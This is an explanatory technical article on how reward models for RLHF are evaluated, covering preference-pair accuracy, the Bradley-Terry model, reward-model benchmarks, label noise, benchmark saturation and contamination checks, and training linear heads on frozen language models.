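# Evaluating alignment methods with reward-modelling benchmarks: what test accuracy on preference pairs can and cannot show

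## What preference-pair accuracy measures

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher when the answer is better. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model stands in for human judgement on far more answers than people could read, researchers need to check how good it is. They usually measure its test accuracy, which is the share of comparisons held back from training in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

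Researchers use preference-pair accuracy to rank reward models, to compare methods of training them, and to get an early indication of whether a method will produce a better-aligned language model. It is much stronger evidence for some of these uses than for others.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how labellers read two answers side by side and mark a preference on a scale, which in Anthropic's early work had eight steps, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Training then usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only the winner. Other pairs come from ratings. UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by a language model, pairs the highest-rated answer to each prompt with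 a randomly chosen lower-rated one. For a mathematics problem, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

The label is always relative to the other answer in the pair. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one is then just the less bad of the two.

Which model wrote the answers also matters. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is here the language model that developers want to improve. An on-policy pair is one whose two answers both came from that model. People who collect preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from any recent model of the same family.

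To build the reward model, developers normally start from a pretrained language model, the backbone. It turns the prompt and answer into a long list of internal activations, and a linear head, a single weight vector, turns the activations at the last token into one score by a weighted sum. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone takes it from a model for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ at

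$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$ gives the second form, where $m$ is the margin, the chosen score minus the rejected score. The labeller picks the chosen answer 50% of the time when the margin is 0 and about 82% of the time when it is 1.5.

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, averaged over the training pairs. A pair with a margin of 1.5 has a loss of 0.20, a pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69, and a pair that the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −6, has a loss of 6.0. The size of the gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the predicted probability, so it is close to its maximum of 1 for the badly wrong pair and 0.18 for the pair with a margin of 1.5.

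This statistical approach is not specific to language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the idea of predicting a competitor's strength from a weighted sum of features to 1973, and the treatment of Bradley-Terry as a special case of logistic regression to 1988. A linear head on fixed activations is the same statistical model, with a language model's activations as the features.

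The model makes assumptions that real labels often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single score captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and labels are independent across pairs, so it doesn't matter who did the labelling. If labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, their preferences are not transitive, and no set of single scores can order all three pairs correctly. Even the best reward model can then reach only two-thirds accuracy on those pairs.

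### Best-of-N and PPO

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. One is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy towards higher reward. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse. It stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the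 model as it was before PPO training. PPO then maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves what the ideal solution to this problem looks like:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

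The optimal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. PPO only approximates this solution, but the formula makes it easy to see which changes to a reward model would alter the trained policy, and then to check whether they would also change the reward model's accuracy.

### Test accuracy on four pairs

For a set $S$ of held-out pairs, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as

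$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_r)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c)=r(x,y_r)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correctly ordered pair earns one point, a tie half a point, and a wrongly ordered pair nothing. The same formula works for the implicit reward, the score that a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) assigns through its change in answer probabilities.

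Here are four invented pairs with invented scores.

| Prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the tides to a child | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fix this sorting function | −3.0 | −3.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Suggest a name for a cat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | ½ |
| What is a safe dose of this painkiller? | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The points sum to 2.5 out of 4, an accuracy of 62.5%.

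Conventions for ties differ, so anyone comparing two published accuracies should check which convention each uses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) requires the chosen answer to score strictly higher, which would lower the accuracy in the table to 50%. Under that rule, a reward model that gives every answer the same score gets 0%, while the half-point rule gives it 50%, the same as guessing. Exact ties are rare when scores have many digits but much more common when a judge gives whole-number ratings. Labels can also be tied. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) drops every comparison that the human voter declared a tie before computing accuracy.

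### Changes that leave accuracy where it was

Adding 5 to both scores for the sorting function makes them 2.0 and 1.9, but the margin is still 0.1 and accuracy is still 62.5%. The Bradley-Terry loss does not change either, so training does not determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. Zhao concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 2.0 does not mean that an answer is good. This is harmless for best-of-N, which only compares answers to one prompt, and for the ideal policy, where the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor and cancels. It does matter when developers compare scores across prompts. In rejection sampling, they fine-tune the policy on its own best answers, and Lambert describes a version that pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. The constants then affect which prompts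 remain, so two reward models of equal accuracy can select quite different training data.

Now multiply every score in the table by ten. The margins become 15, 1, 0 and −2, and accuracy is again 62.5%. Best-of-N would also pick the same answers as before. PPO would not produce the same policy. In the formula for the ideal policy, multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Take the two answers about the tides, suppose that the reference policy writes them equally often, and set $\beta$ to 1. With the original scores the ideal policy prefers the chosen answer by about 4.5 to 1. With the stretched scores it prefers it by more than three million to one. Developers can undo a uniform stretch by rescaling the scores or adjusting $\beta$. An uneven one, which spreads out the scores on some prompts and squeezes them on others, is harder to correct, and accuracy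 is equally insensitive to it as long as the order within each pair survives. (The spread of scores over a policy's answers to a prompt, the reward variance, matters a good deal in reinforcement learning.)

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of an error. On the painkiller prompt, the reward model scores the worse answer 0.2 higher than the better one. If the worse answer's score rose from 1.4 to 7.2, the margin would fall to −6.0 and accuracy would stay the same, but the average Bradley-Terry loss over the four pairs would more than triple, from 0.58 to 1.89. The ideal policy, again with $\beta$ at 1 and both answers equally likely at the start, would be 1.2 times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one with the smaller error, and about 400 times as likely with the larger. The larger error can also change which answer best-of-N picks when there are other candidates. A good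 third answer scoring 3.0 would beat the worse answer at 1.4 but lose to it at 7.2. Shang and colleagues criticise ranking accuracy in general for treating all incorrect rankings as equal.

A more serious gap concerns answers that are not in the test. The table contains eight answers. Best-of-16 on the same four prompts would produce 64, possibly none of them among the eight, and the user would see the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If the reward model gives a 9 to any painkiller answer that sounds confident and runs to three paragraphs, the table will not show it. PPO makes this worse because it shifts the policy towards whatever scores highly, and so towards kinds of answer that were rare when people collected the pairs. A single label also leaves much unspecified. In Zhao's example, a labeller prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The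 label does not show how much the labeller valued caution or brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. The reward model has to infer all of that from other pairs, and a test can check the result only for the kinds of answer it contains.

### Three claims that share one number

Suppose a paper reports 78% test accuracy for a new way of training reward models and 75% for the old way. Readers tend to draw three conclusions from this, each of which needs different evidence: that the new reward model agrees better with the labels, that the new method is better, and that a policy trained with the new reward model will behave better.

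Accuracy directly measures agreement with the labels on the test pairs. To support a claim about a difference in that agreement, a researcher only has to show that the test pairs were not in the training data and that there are enough of them for the difference to exceed item-sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a finite set. A claim about what people prefer in general also requires evidence about who or what produced the labels and how often those labels are wrong.

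A claim about a training method covers reward models that nobody has trained yet. If each method is run only once, the gap between the two reward models may come from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. To support the claim, a researcher needs several seeds per method, the same data and backbone for both methods, and equal effort in tuning. The researcher also needs test pairs from more than one source and a check that the gain does not come from surface features such as answer length. The comparison itself is often simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, proposes feeding the policy's internal activations into the reward model, and compares accuracy with and without that input on 1,024 pairs sampled from the UltraFeedback test set.

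Testing reward models on more preference pairs or with more seeds cannot establish that optimising against them improves the policy's behaviour. As the stretched scores above show, two reward models can have identical accuracy on every possible set of pairs and still lead PPO to different policies. To show that behaviour improves, the researcher has to run the optimisation with the same starting policy and comparable settings for each reward model, then judge the resulting answers by some standard other than the reward model used to produce them. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method that learns from the strength of preferences, tests whether the method improves policies "rather than merely improving reward model statistics". It trains policies on three simulated robot-movement tasks and a highway-merging task, with five runs per configuration, and measures performance on the tasks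 themselves, where the true reward is known.

### Why accuracy became the standard

Few people run that last kind of experiment, mostly because it is expensive. Measuring accuracy requires only labelled pairs and one pass of the reward model over each answer. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, contains 5,970 answers, which a reward model of ordinary size can score in minutes. A full reinforcement learning run takes much longer. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, as saying that the final reinforcement learning runs for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability, and that an improved version took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. A typical comparison of reward models uses much smaller runs, but it has to repeat them for every reward model and, ideally, every seed.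 Frick and colleagues call the quality of the language model after RLHF the "ultimate test" of a reward model, but say that measuring it is prohibitively expensive. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe avoiding that expense as the purpose of a good benchmark.

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it is expensive, and the result is hard to interpret. If the policy performs badly, the cause may be the reward model, the learning rate or a penalty that was too weak. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the result depends on the algorithm, the network architecture, the compute used and other settings, and that it is unclear which of these matter most. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not depend on these policy-training choices, because it is measured without training a policy. The survey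 also points out that human approval is used for both training and evaluation, so failures in one tend to occur with failures in the other. Held-out accuracy has the same problem. If the same labellers judged the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model that has learned their mistakes gets credit for them.

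## Choosing test pairs and checking their labels

Anyone who measures test accuracy must choose which answers to compare and who or what decides which is better. Most researchers take both choices from a public benchmark. These benchmarks differ so much that 70% accuracy is poor on one and strong on another.

### From pairs to sets of four

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Most of the prompts come from existing tests of language models. The team looked for pairs in which one answer is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The Allen Institute for AI's launch post lists four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Three of the five best models at launch were language models trained with DPO, which the team scored using their implicit rewards.

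RM-Bench (2024) draws on the same pool of prompts. It has three versions of each correct and each incorrect answer, written in different styles, and pairs every correct version with every incorrect one, which makes nine pairs per prompt. Pairs are easy when style favours the correct answer, hard when it favours the incorrect one, and normal when it favours neither. The overall score is the average of the accuracies on these three groups, so it can hide large differences between them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that averages 67.6%, but scores 88.9% on easy pairs and 42.1% on hard ones.

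RMB (2024) takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and uses a language model to judge which answer is better. The benchmark includes both pairs and larger sets of answers, in which the preferred answer is compared with every other candidate.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,038 pairs in this part. The second takes questions from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and compares correct with incorrect answers to the same question.

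| Benchmark | Source of prompts | What decides the label | Format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing tests | Verifiable flaws, refusal rules | Pairs | 50% |
| RM-Bench | RewardBench's pool | Correctness, refusal rules | Nine pairs per prompt | 50% |
| RMB | WildChat | A language model | Pairs and larger sets | 50% on pairs |
| PPE, preference | Chatbot Arena | Visitors' votes | Pairs | 50% |
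| PPE, correctness | Five existing tests | An answer key or program | Correct against incorrect | 50% on pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly unpublished user prompts | Depends on the domain | One correct answer in four | 25% |

### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished user prompts. In five domains, each prompt comes with one correct and three incorrect answers, and a reward model earns the point only if it scores the correct answer highest. Random scores would earn 25%. The last column below shows results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in their table, which averages 84.1%.

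| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect answers | How the team checked the labels | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then people | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote of sampled answers, then people | 77.6 |
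| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should refuse | GPT-4o with written rules, then people | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not each item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong, alongside several correct answers | People | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt counts for more in a domain with fewer prompts. One prompt in precise instruction following moves the overall score by about 0.10 points, and one in Focus moves it by about 0.03.

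Ties has its own scoring rule, which has two parts. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score all of them above any wrong one without scoring some correct answers much higher than others. Suppose it gives red 4.0, green 3.5, violet 1.0 and the wrong answer, brown, 0.5. The model satisfies the accuracy part of the rule because every correct answer scores higher than brown. The other part requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The model fails this part because violet is only 0.5 ahead of brown, while red is 3.0 ahead of violet. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts, so it depends on the size of the margins, which ordinary accuracy ignores.

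Researchers sometimes depart from these rules, which can change how models rank. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because it does not fit the method under test, and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain for development, so only 60 remain in precise instruction following. In Malik and colleagues' table, LMUnit, a judge based on Llama 3.1 70B, leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 80.5% to 79.5%, but without Ties, Gemini leads by 79.2% to 78.5%. *RM-OPD* (2026) expands each set of four answers into three pairs. If each pair counts separately, a reward model that always ranks the correct answer second scores 67% instead of zero.

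Language models that act as judges need extra care. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. This gave judges a small advantage over reward models, which had one attempt. With ratings, a correct answer that tied for first place with one other earned half a point. Judges can also favour whichever answer they read first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, presents each pair in both orders and averages the results.

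### Who wrote the answers

Anyone who builds a test set has to decide which models the answers come from. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. If most of the chosen answers in a test came from Llama, reward models built on Llama would gain an advantage unrelated to how well they judge answers. Malik and colleagues therefore used answers from 20 models in their test set.

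For precise instruction following, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. With answers from different models, a reward model might have to compare an otherwise good answer that breaks the constraint with a poor one that meets it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

How the wrong answers were produced also matters. Some incorrect answers in Factuality are ordinary mistakes, while others come from models that the team told to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected the ordinary mistakes less often, so a test made entirely of planted errors would overstate how well they detect real ones. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of long counselling conversations, the chosen answer is always the original counsellor's and the rejected one always comes from a language model, so a reward model could score well by recognising machine-written text.

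### Scores in 2026 and newer benchmarks

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 for a judge that uses rubrics, checklists and tools before it decides. The same language model scores 81.1% without them. The judge's score rises to 86.0% when it is also given evidence specific to each item, such as a reference answer, but ordinary reward models are not given that evidence, so their scores are not directly comparable with this one. On RM-Bench, the highest average in *Patterning in Practice* is 96.0%, for a later version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

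Several newer benchmarks cover specialised uses. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses sets of two, three and four long research reports. It tests whether a reward model picks the best report and whether it ranks the whole set correctly. With four reports, random scoring gives the correct order one time in 24 on average. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences, using pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and ranking consistency.

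*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests how well reward-model scores compare across prompts, which matters for filtering training data and which none of the pair-based benchmarks measure. It selects the top-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts and checks their human ratings. One experiment compared otherwise identical reward models trained with and without a term that teaches the average rating of each prompt's answers. Without the term, accuracy on pairs was slightly higher, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the selected answers were rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A second experiment took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average for separate answers to the same prompt. This cannot change the order within any pair, but it lowered the rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A reward model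 intended for filtering data across prompts therefore needs a test of this kind as well.

### Votes and answer keys

Human votes and answer keys support different claims. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes shows how well a reward model predicts the choices of the site's visitors. This is useful to developers who want to know whether users will like an answer, but it is poor evidence that the model favors correct answers. Voters can prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, and most will not check the facts.

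An answer key removes that problem. Accuracy then shows whether a reward model can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on questions of that kind, but it shows little about whether the model can judge tone, tact or how much detail a reader wants. Answer keys are also limited to tasks whose answers can be checked. Safety labels are only partly objective, because whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy. Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request on which developers disagree.

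When a language model labels the test pairs, as in RMB, test accuracy measures agreement with that model. These labels are a reasonable substitute for human labels only if someone has compared the two. A reward model trained on labels from the same language model has an advantage on the test.

How much the choice matters depends on which reward models are being compared. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.89. But the correlation calculated from their published scores falls to about 0.5 without three models that they deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which score badly on everything. Among the leading public reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the correlation was 0.03. Either kind of label is enough to identify a broken reward model easily.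 Among good models, a high score on correctness is a weak guide to how well a model predicts votes, so a developer who cares about both needs to measure them separately.

### How often annotators agree

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, is among the most widely used sources of human preference pairs. Anthropic reported about 63% agreement. Wang and colleagues describe this as agreement between annotators, while Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes it as agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators. Wu also had 50 online participants judge a selection of the dataset's shorter pairs. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

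Specialists who compare answers of clearly different quality do much better. For *PRMB*, three licensed therapists each judged 200 pairs without seeing the labels. They chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and their majority vote matched it in 96%. *PRMB* had already removed pairs with trivially bad answers, so this agreement doesn't come only from easy cases.

Agreement between people roughly indicates how many labels are wrong. If two people make mistakes independently, each at rate $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. An agreement of 63% then implies that each is wrong about 24% of the time. If the researchers in the HH-RLHF comparison were always right, the annotators' error rate would be 37%. Both figures assume that one answer in every pair is better. That is doubtful for many pairs from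 everyday conversation, and some of the "errors" are differences in taste.

Labels can also be wrong for mundane reasons. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by reading the data, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### What label errors do to accuracy

Suppose that a reward model orders a fraction $a$ of the test pairs correctly and that a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches the label when both are right, with probability $a(1-e)$. It also matches when both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$, because a pair has only two possible orders. The accuracy that the researcher observes is therefore

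$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e \;=\; e+a(1-2e).$$

With 10% wrong labels, a reward model with a true accuracy of 95% appears to have 86%, and one with 90% appears to have 82%. The scores are lower and also closer together, since every difference shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. Five points become four. At the 24% error rate estimated for HH-RLHF they become about two and a half, so a researcher needs many more pairs to detect the same improvement. Even a perfect reward model cannot exceed $1-e$, which is 90% in the first case and about 76% in the second. (With one correct answer in four, the ceiling is the same, but a model that errs lands on the mislabelled answer only about a third of the time, so the second term falls to roughly $(1-a)e/3$.)

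A researcher who has estimated $e$ can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{\text{observed}-e}{1-2e}.$$

The usual way to estimate $e$ is to have careful annotators relabel a random sample of the test pairs, as *PRMB* did. Correcting for label errors can give an impossible accuracy. For example, an observed accuracy of 93% with 10% label errors would imply a true accuracy of 104%. Chance or a bad estimate of $e$ could explain this, but so could a failure of the independence assumption.

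That assumption fails when annotators make a systematic mistake and the reward model has learned to make it too. Suppose that annotators mislabel 10% of pairs because a confident tone misleads them. Reward model A has a true accuracy of 95% on every kind of pair, so it scores 86%. Reward model B is also right on 95% of the correctly labelled pairs, but it has learned the annotators' mistake and repeats it on 80% of the mislabelled ones. It scores $0.95\times0.9+0.8\times0.1$, or 93.5%, which is above the supposed ceiling of 90%. B therefore scores 7.5 points higher than A, although its true accuracy is only 87.5%.

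More pairs from the same annotators would only confirm the wrong result, and so would a majority vote of several people with the same weakness. A researcher can instead relabel a sample using a different process, such as a fact-check, a program, or an expert with more time. If B's lead disappears on that sample, errors in the original labels were the cause.

### Swapping training labels on purpose

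Errors in the training labels are a different problem, and test accuracy is a fairly poor way to find them. In the first part of Wu's study, participants chose the better of two answers and then had to justify their choice, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected. They noticed in only 9% of these cases, and many explained what was good about the answer they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu takes it as a sign that many preference labels do not reflect a stable opinion.

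Wu tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by training on all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu used two backbones, training DeBERTa (86 million parameters) with five seeds and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) with three.

Accuracy reacted slowly. It fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and, for DeBERTa, was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Only at 50%, where the labels carry no information, did it drop to chance. The average margin shrank much sooner. It had halved by about 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Meanwhile the scores became more closely tied to the length of the answer. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% or 20% swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell back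 to 0.15 as the scores bunched together near zero. (Wu's main text gives 0.39 for that condition, but this is a rank correlation, which is not comparable with the 0.16 for clean labels.)

Wu concludes that corruption is practically invisible in accuracy figures, which is fair at 10% corruption but too strong at 50%. The shrinking margin is less alarming than it looks, because the Bradley-Terry loss produces it even when the reward model ranks answers just as well. If 90% of labellers would choose the same answer in a pair, the loss pushes the margin towards the logarithm of 9, or 2.2. If 19% of labels are then swapped at random, only 75% favour that answer and the ideal margin halves to 1.1, but the better answer still gets the higher score. The growing link with length is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that the reward model relies more on simple cues as the labels get worse.

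Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% it reversed after random swaps of half of all labels. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed its preference on 23%. Real annotators presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so experiments with random swaps probably make reward models look more robust than they are.

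Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on clean labels. The answers improved less as Wu swapped more labels, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. But the scores that each reward model gave its own selections rose with N, even for the model trained on noise. This is bound to happen because the maximum rises as more answers are scored, so a rising reward is not evidence of better answers. The experiment would have been cleaner if people had judged the selections, because the judging model shares its training data with the others.

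### Saturation

The leading scores on RewardBench passed 95% within about a year. Zhilin Wang (2025) reports in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the best Skywork model reached 97.8%. That model disagreed with the label on about one pair in 45, and a label error rate of 2% would account for nearly all of those disagreements. Differences between scores at this level depend more on the few odd pairs that remain than on the quality of the reward models.

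Gains on RewardBench had stopped carrying over reliably to other tests well before that. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, but at other times worsened or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models, 16 came from the same base model or used very similar training data.

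RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement overall, but not in every domain. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model already scores 96.7% on Safety and 98.4% on Focus, compared with 66.3% on precise instruction following. Any further gain in the average therefore has to come mostly from the other four domains. Two of these have fewer than 200 prompts, and another has barely 100.

### Leakage

High scores can also come from training data that contains the test. The best-documented case involves the 81,973 preference pairs described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which were used to train several of the top models on RewardBench. Of these pairs, 27,785 came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and having it generate both the user's prompt and the answer.

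Nathan Lambert compared the two sets and published the results in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. The matches he lists by subset add up to 673. If no prompt appears twice, that is 23% of RewardBench, including about half of its mathematics problems and 30% of its coding problems. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model then reproduced them when asked to generate new ones, which would explain the overlap without anyone having copied the benchmark on purpose.

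*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers removed 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the data, and released the rest as version 0.2. The reward models they trained on it still scored 93.1% and 94.3% on RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, which did not exist when they chose their data, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected data scores 75.3%, and its predecessor scores 75.8%. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to explain why these models did well.

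A benchmark can also lose its value without any copied prompts, if developers keep whatever data and settings raise the score. Malik and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing results on the two versions of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for other people's reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which they read as "a potential of metric capture to version 1". The result is consistent with that reading, but they are right to be cautious, because the difference could have other causes. Other people's models differ more in size, backbone and training data, and Malik and colleagues' own set includes models they deliberately made bad, which raises the correlation.

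Zhilin Wang found a more direct test for models whose training data is secret. JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, has 154 knowledge items that tell the answering model to repeat its final letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points, or seven to nine items. A fifth, the newest and the one with the largest training set, lost 13.6 points, or about 21 items. It fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, below a Skywork model trained on less data. Wang calls leakage possible but not definite, which seems right. The result does show that part of the newest model's lead on these items depended on the repeated-letter format.

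### How to check for overlap

Lambert's script is a good starting point. It searches for any run of 7 to 13 words that a test prompt shares with a training prompt. The procedure below adds steps to catch what it misses.

1. List everything the reward model learned from, including the datasets from which others were compiled. For synthetic prompts, note which model wrote them. The backbone's own pretraining data is usually out of reach, and the write-up should mention that.
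2. When splitting one's own data, split by prompt. If one prompt has several pairs, a random split by pair puts the same prompt, and often the same answers, on both sides.
3. Search for shared runs of words in the prompts and then in the answers, which the original script does not compare. Strip out standard instructions first, or they will match everywhere. Keep the numbers: the script's default settings drop single characters, so two arithmetic problems that differ only in their digits can look identical.
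4. Read the strongest matches and a random sample of the weak ones. Seven shared words may be a copied prompt or just a common way to ask for a Python function.
5. Search for paraphrases by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Zhilin Wang points out that a reworded question escapes a search for shared words, as can a multiple-choice question with its options shuffled or relabelled from "A)" to "a.".
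6. Remove the matching pairs from the training data, train again, and report the score before and after. If retraining costs too much, report accuracy separately for test prompts with and without a match. A gap may also mean that the matched prompts are easier, so compare it with the gap for a reward model that never saw the data.
7. If the training data is secret, change details of the test that should not matter, as Wang did, and compare the drop with that of similar models.

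A benchmark that is uncontaminated at release may not stay that way. RewardBench 2 used mostly unpublished prompts and reports no overlap between them and 20 common tests of language models, but the prompts are now public and future datasets may contain them. A useful safeguard alongside any public score is a private test set of a few hundred pairs, with labels that someone has checked and answers from the policy the developer wants to improve.

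## Training a linear head on a frozen language model

A linear head on a frozen backbone takes the least compute to train of any reward model, because the researcher fits only the head and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the head has about 2,000 weights, and a laptop can fit them in seconds once the activations are on disk. Researchers therefore use linear heads to compare datasets and training losses, either before training the whole model or instead of training it. How well the results carry over to full training depends on what the researchers are comparing.

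### The procedure

1. Split the pairs by prompt into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the backbone once over each prompt and answer. For every layer of interest, reduce the activations to one vector per answer, either by taking the last token's activations or by averaging over all the answer's tokens. At 2,048 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, 10,000 pairs take up about 160 MB per layer.
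3. Subtract the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's vector, which gives one difference vector $d$ per pair. Divide each activation by its standard deviation in the training set, so that the penalty in the next step treats them all alike.
4. Fit the weight vector $w$ by logistic regression on the differences, with no intercept and with a penalty on large weights. Many software packages insist on two classes. Reversing the sign of a random half of the differences and labelling those 0 satisfies the software without changing the loss.
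5. Choose the layer, the pooling rule (last token or average) and the strength of the penalty on the validation pairs.
6. Compute accuracy on the test pairs once. The head orders a pair correctly if $w^\top d>0$.

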